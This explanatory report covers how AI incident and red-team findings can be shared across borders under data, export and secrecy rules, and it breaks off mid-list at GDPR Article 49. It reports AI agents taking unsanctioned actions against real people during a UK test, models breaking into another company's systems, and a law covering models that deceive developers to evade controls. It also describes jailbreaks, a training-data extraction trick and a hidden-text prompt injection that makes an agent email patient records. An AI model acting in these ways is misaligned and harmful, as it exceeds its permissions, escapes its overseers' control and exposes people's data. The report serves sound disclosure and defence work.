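# Sharing AI incident and red-team findings across borders under data, export and secrecy restrictions

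## What an AI finding contains and what can stop it at a border

A finding is a record of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system failed, or of how a person could make it fail. Findings come from companies, governments and independent researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses, and from the people who run those systems and see them fail in daily use. A finding can be a single test score or a very large file of logs. The people who need it often live in another country, because a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, supply the leading models to much of the world.

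Anyone who wants to send a finding abroad may run into five kinds of restriction:

- Privacy law limits what an organisation may do with information about identifiable people, including sending it to another country.
- Data-localisation rules oblige whoever holds certain data to keep it in the country, or to get approval before sending it out.
- Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign persons.
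- Classification allows a government to mark information secret and show it only to cleared people with a need to know it.
- Confidentiality duties come from contracts, from the protection of trade secrets, and from the rules that bind officials who handle company information.

Six groups do most of the sending and receiving:

- Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China, build the models and are usually best placed to repair them.
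- Outside researchers at universities, security firms and non-profits look for flaws without working for the developer.
- CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams) are national bodies that receive reports of cyber problems and pass them on to the organisations affected.
- AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, among them the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both members of an international network founded in 2024.
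- Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services, receive the reports that developers owe under law or under a code they have signed.
- Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, hold secret intelligence about attackers and look at what a finding means for national security.

### Incidents, red-teaming, jailbreaks and evaluation results

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. In July 2026 the UK institute was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. The agents had access to the open internet, and according to AISI's *Incident Report* they took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*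 reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real-world harm. The same month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious case, in which models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Whether an event with no victims counts as an incident depends on whose definition applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" as well as harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires harm that has already happened, and the EU AI Act mostly does too. California's SB 53, a statute on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), also mostly requires harm, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer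 to get round controls if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The 19 British actions would therefore belong in the database but would probably not be a "serious incident" under EU law. The OECD offered *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* as a benchmark for all jurisdictions, but California then wrote its own threshold and New York copied California's.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before others do. It can turn up a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two. In April 2026, red-teamers at the UK institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours. The other, "Do Anything Now", was the best-known early jailbreak, a block of text that users pasted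 in alongside a forbidden question to make ChatGPT answer it. Both were universal, meaning they worked on many different requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, to see how close it could get to a working attack. It scored 32%, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Leading US models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. A government can use such a score to judge what the model's users might be able to do, even if no incident has occurred.

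Reporting forms often use other words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" for any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Safety engineers tend to use "hazard" for a condition that may lead to an incident, and security professionals call it a "vulnerability".

### Six layers of detail

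Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that makes a model help with cyberattacks. The researcher could send a colleague abroad anything from a one-sentence description to the complete finding. The finding has several layers of detail, and the sender can usually separate them.

The bare conclusion is that a named model gives prohibited help under some kind of attack. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they also need the model's version, the route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most of the reporting systems in their survey ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

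A severity rating shows how bad the problem is. Anthropic published a draft five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, saying that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity to each other. A month earlier, US officials had heard that outside companies had jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak backed only by "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that its source was a highly credible partner. The two sides were arguing over a conclusion without a shared severity rating or, it seems, a shared record of the evidence.

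A finding also describes the type of technique used and why it works, in enough detail for an expert to recognise it. It may include the exact text of the working prompts, which a recipient can use to check its own system quickly, but which a criminal who obtains them can use just as quickly.

Full transcripts and logs record the whole exchange, including the model's answers and tool use. Investigators need them to work out why something happened. Sidhu and colleagues list user interactions, agents' actions and changes in permissions among the records worth keeping. They also note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and cite research on de-anonymisation as a reason for caution even where an organisation has replaced names with codes.

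Last is access to the model itself, so that recipients can run their own tests instead of trusting someone else's. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
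- With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it.

Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also reveals more about the model. The probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs can let a tester work out parts of its architecture, and a tester who can probe the safety filters learns how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts and remote interfaces that never hand over the model's parameters. They concede that these measures take staff time and expertise that companies may not have.

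The table shows how each of the five restrictions typically applies to each of the six layers. How they apply in a particular case depends on the countries and people involved.

| Layer | Privacy law | Data localisation | Export control | Classification | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, if it concerns weapons or intelligence | Often, if the tester works under contract |
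| Severity rating | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, if it rests on secret threat intelligence | Often, if the tester works under contract |
| Description of the method | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, if it conveys controlled technical knowledge | Sometimes, if it concerns weapons or intelligence | Often, if it reveals how safeguards work |
| Working prompts | Sometimes, if they come from real users | Sometimes, if they come from real users | Sometimes, if they contain controlled technical knowledge | Sometimes, if they concern weapons or intelligence | Often, if the tester works under contract |
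| Full transcripts and logs | Usually, if real users appear in them | Often, if they sit in a country with such rules | Sometimes, if the model's answers contain controlled knowledge | Sometimes, if a government ran the test | Usually |
| Access to the model | Sometimes, if testers can see user data | Sometimes, if testing moves stored data abroad | Most exposed | Sometimes, if the government holds a special version | Usually, through the terms of access |

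Privacy and localisation problems arise mostly in the logs, so a sender can often avoid them by removing or cleaning the logs. Export controls mainly affect technical substance and access, and US officials used an export-control directive against Fable 5 in June 2026. Classification and confidentiality can reach even the top row, so a sender who cuts a finding down to one sentence may still have no right to send it. Developers keep similar discretion. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company may give governments model information and evaluation results, but only "where appropriate" and subject to confidentiality.

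If a model has produced child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, an obstacle that none of the columns covers. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their own form screens for such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Why recipients abroad need findings

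The most obvious reason to share AI findings across borders is that people in many countries use the same model. Anthropic, for example, put Fable 5 back into service for users worldwide in July 2026. A prompt that defeats the model's safeguards in one country is likely to defeat them in others, where an institute or CSIRT may need to warn hospitals or power companies.

A technique may also work on models from other developers. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, researchers tested prompts written against one model on others. The method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Success also varies by model. NIST reported that when the US institute applied one common jailbreaking technique to DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

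Numbers like these make the conclusion alone a poor warning for the developer of a different model. The developer learns only that its model might have the same weakness, and the odds could be anywhere from slight to near certain. To find out, it needs to test the model with the original method or prompts, which are harder to send. Having the prompts doesn't guarantee a fix, either. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

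Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so whoever discovers it has to notify each company separately. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI Security Priorities* after interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society: a failure one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again.

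Governments do not fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Where a duty exists, it covers only what one company or body controls. None of the twenty has an authority responsible for spotting the same failure in several models, so an official there may learn of it only if someone abroad chooses to tell them.

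### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people use loosely for any exchange of AI findings. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share findings with each other.

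Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, to help participants learn and prevent incidents. It is generally voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting follows a particular event, within a set period, and a law or an order usually requires it. Reports normally go one way, from a company to an authority, to help the authority oversee the field. During incident response, information moves in real time, in whatever direction the emergency requires, to help contain the damage and recover.

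One event can lead to response, sharing and reporting. After the British agents misbehaved, the institute responded by declaring an incident, ending the tests and quarantining the test environments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It shared what happened by publishing an account that other testers could learn from. If a statute had required the institute to notify a regulator, that notice would have been reporting.

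The Frontier Model Forum argues that confusion between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting makes companies disclose less. If telling a sharing group about a worrying result can trigger a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will advise it to withhold the result. Requiring companies to report every anomaly and near miss has a similar effect, because early warnings they might have exchanged informally become regulatory events. It also leaves authorities with more reports than they can sort. A duty to report doesn't by itself ensure that anyone who receives the reports can act on them.

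The argument about incentives is plausible, but the brief offers no measurements to support it, and a broad duty would bind the Forum's own members. The line between mandatory and voluntary reporting is also less settled than the brief suggests. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect data on near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California already requires reports of one kind of event that need not cause harm, a model deceiving its developer. A developer subject to that law that wants to warn a foreign institute about such an event must therefore determine whether it may send the warning and whether it must also file a report at home.

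## Rating a finding and deciding how much detail to send

Before looking at any particular law, the sender has to decide how serious the finding is and how much detail each recipient needs to act on it. Sending less detail abroad reduces the legal work, but if the sender cuts too much, recipients may not be able to use the report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SceneJailEval*, complain that mainstream methods of judging jailbreaks only label them "yes" or "no", without measuring how much harm they could do. The draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, grades harm for cyberattacks only. An assessor scores the jailbreak on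 four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
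| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort separates knowing the technique from running an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

A jailbreak can be very hard to operate and still help an expert hacker a great deal, because ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models and capability gain concerns skill at hacking.

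The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. One of its examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A textbook example of SQL injection, an old and well-documented way to attack a website's database, gets CJS-0.

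If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how famous or easy the technique is. Assessors may use their judgment to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it because one particular output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

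It makes sense to send the four scores along with the level, because findings at the same level can need different handling. The scores are added together, so a modest technique that everyone knows can reach a similar total to a powerful one that only one researcher knows. The well-known technique calls for a quick public warning, while the powerful one should be kept secret until the developer has a fix. Including the scores adds almost nothing to the length of the report and gives an attacker very little.

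Discoverability also depends on what the sender does. A technique known only to one trusted reporter scores 0, but the score rises if the report leaks.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic explains capability gain by imagining someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell flaw at different dates. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs.

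Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large capability gain. If the jailbreak found only this one flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. An assessor could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

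If a present-day model did the same thing, the finding would be CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the stop rule applies. The rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A rating needs a date and a note of what the assessor compared the model with. Without them, an official abroad who receives a CJS-3 rating six months late can't tell whether it still holds.

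The baseline includes other AI models, which keep improving. If every widely available model can eventually do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks it in one more model will score zero. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same problem in companies' risk assessments. A fixed baseline is consistent but could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline responds to events, but it may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in the accepted level of danger. The Forum left the question open. The CJS draft uses a moving baseline, which suits a developer deciding what to fix first. A government that wants to know the total danger would need a second, fixed measure.

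### The drafters and their critics

Anthropic wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Several of these companies sell AI models, so they have an interest in how outsiders rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's interest was especially direct, because the US government had just restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic's own tests had shown that several less capable models could reproduce the same behaviour. The jailbreak would therefore score low for capability gain on the new scale. Rating capability gain is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent, but it also favours Anthropic, which proposed it.

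In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale and want other developers to join in, but they object to developers grading reports about their own models, usually by rules that outsiders can't see. A company that boasts that its models survive outside attacks has a reason to play down a successful one, and a flaw that one developer puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". Both authors report jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them, so they know the process from the side of reporters, who don't decide the rating.

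The floor rule only partly answers their complaint, because it stops a developer from lowering the total afterwards but not from giving low scores on the axes in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, raises a different concern, that the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act alone on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has the same weakness. The newsletter cites research finding that teams who chose what to repair by CVSS severity alone did no better than chance. It also notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS-driven repair mandates with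 a method that takes account of circumstances. A CSIRT abroad should probably treat a CJS level as a starting point and then ask which hospitals, banks or ministries have given the model access to something important.

There are at least two other scales. One is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which is being developed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It was at version 0.8 in mid-2026 and covers more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of AIVSS, describes OWASP as the most natural place for a common standard. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented in AIVSS, alongside NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the work to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

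The other scale came from the Frontier Model Forum in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria look very similar to three of Anthropic's four axes, and Anthropic belongs to the Forum. Until one scale becomes standard, a rating of "high" or "critical" means little to a recipient who doesn't know which scale the sender used.

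None of this settles how to rate a finding about biological weapons, fraud or hate speech. Jiang and colleagues warn against applying one set of criteria everywhere. For example, some existing methods score the truthfulness of a model's answer, which is irrelevant if the answer is hate speech. A sender with a finding outside cybersecurity will often have to describe the possible harm in words.

### What an institute should pass on

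A severity rating shows how urgent a finding is, but an institute also has to consider what would happen if the information escaped. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the wider international network. For anything that seems useful to share, officials would consider whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance capability research or threaten national security. The answers put it in one of three tiers:

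- "No brainers" are items with a clear no on both counts, and the institutes should share them by default. An example is a definition of what counts as an AI incident.
- The "gray area" is for doubtful items, which officials judge case by case. Results of tests on a model that is already on the market belong here, as do detailed evaluation methods.
- "High trust" information has a clear yes on at least one count. The institutes should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a particular ally. The results of tests on an unreleased model are in this tier until its release.

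The first risk behind these tiers is leaks, which become more likely with every additional recipient. Thurnherr points out that leaked evaluation material can be dangerous, as well as leaked model weights. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators often have to find a way to elicit it from the model, and an attacker could use the same method. Results can also show a rival which lines of research are worth pursuing.

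The second risk is that companies stop trusting the institute. If it shares their secrets too widely, they may withhold information that the law doesn't require them to provide, and the institute may not know enough to ask for it. Thurnherr accepts that this risk would matter less if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure.

A finding's tier depends on its level of detail as well as its subject. Thurnherr places reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the top tier but adds that less detailed versions could go to the network. Similarly, for most findings, the conclusion and severity rating may belong in a lower tier than the logs.

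None of the framework's categories covers jailbreaks. The closest is detailed evaluation methods, which falls in the gray area. The framework also covers sharing only from the perspective of the two best-informed institutes. The benefits it lists are consensus, trust and capacity, which suit long-term cooperation better than an urgent warning about a model that a recipient's hospitals are using that day. For such a warning, officials would also have to weigh the harm that staying silent could cause.

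### Marking how far a recipient may pass it on

Once a finding has left, the sender depends on the recipient to keep it within bounds. Cybersecurity teams usually state those bounds with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that a British government body devised in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, TLP 2.0, from 2022. It has four main labels:

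- TLP:RED restricts the information to the individuals who receive it.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it with people who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients. A stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's community, such as other security teams, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to share a finding more widely than its label allows has to ask the source first. A sender can put different levels of detail in separate documents, such as a summary marked GREEN and the working prompts marked RED, so that a CSIRT can circulate the warning without waiting for permission to release the rest.

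TLP labels rely on trust because they create no legal duty and carry no penalty. A sender who wants a remedy for a breach also needs a contract or a law. FIRST states that TLP is not a formal classification scheme and that its labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A public body abroad may therefore have to release a document marked RED under its own law. TLP also doesn't specify whether recipients must encrypt a file or when they must delete it.

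Recipients can also misread the wording in good faith. If a safety institute is part of a ministry, "organisation" could mean the institute, the ministry or the whole government. A cloud company that resells another developer's model may have thousands of "clients". Naming the permitted recipients in a sentence next to the label is safer.

### Enough to reproduce, too much to leak

The hardest decision is whether to send the working prompts. A recipient who can't reproduce a finding has to take it on trust, and many won't. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, an article on the bug-bounty platform YesWeHack, pwnii (2026) warns that the people who sort incoming reports will reject claims without verifiable evidence. Language models have made them warier, because an AI assistant writing a report unsupervised may exaggerate a flaw's impact or invent technical details.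 The article promotes a tool for improving such reports, but the problem it describes seems plausible.

Some reporting forms have no place for the necessary detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's AI products and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it.

A report with too much detail becomes a tool for attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The jailbreak prompts in a report may still work on other models after the first developer has fixed the flaw.

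Their compromise is to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms, once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Confidentiality agreements would have exceptions for governments and for other developers whose models have the same flaw. That seems right for publication. It leaves open how much each of those private recipients should get, which depends on the job they have to do:

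| Recipient | Its job | What it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the affected model | Reproduce and repair the flaw | Working prompts, model version, route of access and the relevant parts of the logs |
| Developer of another model | Check its own model for the flaw | A description of the method, and the prompts if it can't test without them |
| Safety institute | Confirm the finding and judge the danger | The four scores with reasons, the method and usually the prompts |
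| CSIRT | Warn organisations that use the model | The conclusion, severity, affected versions and any workaround |
| Regulator | Check whether the developer met its duties | The conclusion, severity, dates and the developer's response, with logs if it investigates |
| Security agency | Judge who might exploit the flaw | The severity and method, and the prompts if it plans to test them |

The severity scores can help with borderline cases. If a technique is already public, withholding the prompts from a foreign institute delays the institute's defence and hardly slows an attacker. If the technique is secret and gives a large capability gain, the report may be the easiest place for an attacker to get it, so the sender has good reason to send a description first and release the prompts only to a named person who will test them.

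A report can often leave out the harmful output. When Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the screenshots sent to the developer had the dangerous parts blacked out. If a jailbreak works on many kinds of request, the sender can also demonstrate it with a question the model should refuse but whose answer would do little damage if leaked. A narrow jailbreak may have no such substitute. An institute that already holds the prompts could then test other developers' models itself and send each developer only the result, although a developer whose model failed would need the prompts to fix it.

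## Clearing personal data and data-localisation rules

Once a sender has decided how much detail a recipient needs, the next job is to look for information about identifiable people in it. Personal data gets into findings in four main ways:

- Real users' conversations. If a failure happens in daily use, the record is somebody's chat, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues.
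- Names in outputs. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his children. Nobody can document that failure fully without writing about him.
- Memorised training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it began to print passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details.
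- Account logs. Developers investigating misuse rely on email addresses, payment details, times of use and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection.

A red-teamer who invents every prompt and works from a test account largely avoids the problems with conversations and account logs. The model's answers may still name real people or repeat training data, so the red-teamer has to check the answers as well as the prompts.

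### Removing personal data before sending

Suppose a nurse in Lyon pastes a patient's letter into an AI agent, and text hidden in the letter makes the agent email the patient's records to a stranger. The hospital wants to warn an institute in Tokyo. It has five options, which it should normally consider in this order:

1. Leave the personal data out. The hospital writes an invented letter, inserts the same hidden text, confirms that the agent misbehaves again and sends only the invented version.
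2. Redact. It sends the real transcript with names, dates and addresses blacked out.
3. Pseudonymise. It replaces the patient's name with a code such as "Patient 1" and keeps the key in Lyon. The institute can then follow who did what, which is often impossible with blacked-out text.
4. Aggregate. It sends totals, for example that the attack worked in 31 of 400 sessions. An official can judge the scale of the problem from that, but an engineer has nothing to test.
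5. Transfer the personal data by a route that the law permits.

Recreating the failure with invented data is best when it works, because it leaves no personal data to clear. It may not work if the failure built up over weeks of real conversation.

Redaction often leaves people recognisable. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and within days New York Times reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chat transcripts usually reveal more than searches do, and software can now draw similar inferences. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models could still infer a good deal after the posts had been run through a commercial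 anonymisation tool.

Redaction can also remove the detail that caused the failure. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it tried to write the name "David Mayer" because, according to OpenAI, one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name. If a tester had replaced the name with a code, the prompt would have worked and the developer would not have seen the failure. Some computer-generated jailbreaks end in an apparently meaningless string that may stop working if a few characters change, and a redaction tool could easily mistake that string for a password.

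Removing personal data can stop a prompt from working, so the sender should run the cleaned prompts again and report how often they still work. Replacing a name with an invented one of the same kind tends to affect the prompt less than blacking it out. If the cleaned version fails, the sender can describe the problem straight away and look for a lawful way to send the original.

### Pseudonymised data and EDPS v SRB

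The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data (information that relates to an identified or identifiable person) but not anonymous data. Pseudonymised data is harder to classify because somebody still holds the key that links it to people.

The EU's highest court addressed this in September 2025, in a case called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the people who wrote them. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions and who found against the SRB. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case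 C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises the main holdings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any further examination of its content, purpose or effect.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for everyone. If a recipient can't realistically identify anyone, the data may not be personal in that recipient's hands.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data. The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

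The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data as the GDPR does. Users often express opinions in their messages to chatbots, so many transcripts will relate to the people who typed them. A developer would be wise to list safety institutes and incident responders as possible recipients in its privacy notice, because it can't give people that information retrospectively.

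The Court's reasoning suggests that the GDPR's export rules may not apply to a coded file if the foreign recipient can't identify anyone in it, but the dispute was not about exports and the Court did not decide this.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applies the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the sender looks at the means each recipient is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including hiring an expert. The chance of identification must be "insignificant in reality", but it doesn't have to be zero. A recipient that acts independently, such as a research institute, is assessed on its own abilities. But if a contractor analyses logs on a developer's instructions and the developer can identify the users, the data is personal for the contractor too.

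The sender must also consider where the data may go next. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the EDPB would treat it as personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient. This is a serious difficulty for AI findings because the natural next recipient is often the model's developer, which may hold the original conversation and could find the user's account by searching for a distinctive sentence. An institute in Tokyo that can't identify anyone itself may therefore still hold personal data if it plans to forward the transcript to the developer.

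A promise not to identify anyone helps only a little, because the draft says that a contractual ban should back up technical measures and does not count as a legal prohibition. A Traffic Light Protocol label has even less force than a contract, so it can't turn a transcript into anonymous data.

The draft sets three technical tests: whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer facts about the person. A dataset counts as anonymous if none of these is possible, and needs further analysis if any of them is. A full conversation is almost always unique, so it will usually fail the first test. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that even probabilistic links to other data count.

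A sender with many recipients can assess each one's ability to identify people in the data, or assume that all of them could use any available technique. The second approach is stricter but quicker, so it is better for an urgent warning. Putting real users' records in a separate file also makes sense, because one identifiable person can bring a whole mixed dataset under the GDPR if the sender doesn't handle the parts separately. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final text could differ.

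### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One would have changed the definition of personal data so that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. This would have written something close to the ruling's second holding into the law itself and could have made coded transcripts easier to send.

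The privacy regulators objected in a joint opinion that the change went beyond the Court's case law and would greatly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Most national governments agreed. A working paper from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), replaced the new definition with an instruction for the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation stops outsiders from identifying people.

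The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, settled its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet agreed a position then, and final negotiations can't begin until it does. A sender should therefore keep using the existing definition and the SRB ruling. The Commission's proposal did not change the GDPR's export routes.

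### Three routes out of the EU

To export data that is still personal, a sender needs a legal basis for using it and a route for sending it abroad. The legal basis is usually the easier part. The GDPR's explanatory recitals recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest, as the Council of the EU noted in its April paper, but that doesn't provide a route for export. Breaching the export rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The UK's version of the GDPR has similar routes.

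The fastest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The sender then needs no further authorisation for the export. The UK, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland have such decisions, so this route suits an urgent report if the recipient is covered. The decision for Canada covers only commercial organisations, so it excludes the government's safety institute. The one for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a certification scheme. A certified developer can receive a transcript this way, but CAISI can't join because it is a government body. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, so senders may want a second route ready.

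Standard contractual clauses are a contract written by the Commission that the sender and recipient sign without changing its terms. The recipient agrees to protect the data and to let the people concerned enforce many of its promises. Since the Court's 2020 ruling, the sender has also had to assess whether the recipient's national law, particularly its surveillance law, would undermine those promises. This assessment can take weeks, so the clauses are a poor choice in an emergency, but they work well between organisations that exchange findings regularly and can sign in advance. Government bodies often can't accept terms that subject them to a foreign court.

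The assessment has to be genuine. In 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data would be adequately protected there. A developer that keeps its logs on a European server but gives a foreign organisation a login may therefore still be exporting them.

Article 49 of the GDPR allows transfers without either of those routes in a few narrow situations. The ones most relevant to safety reports are:

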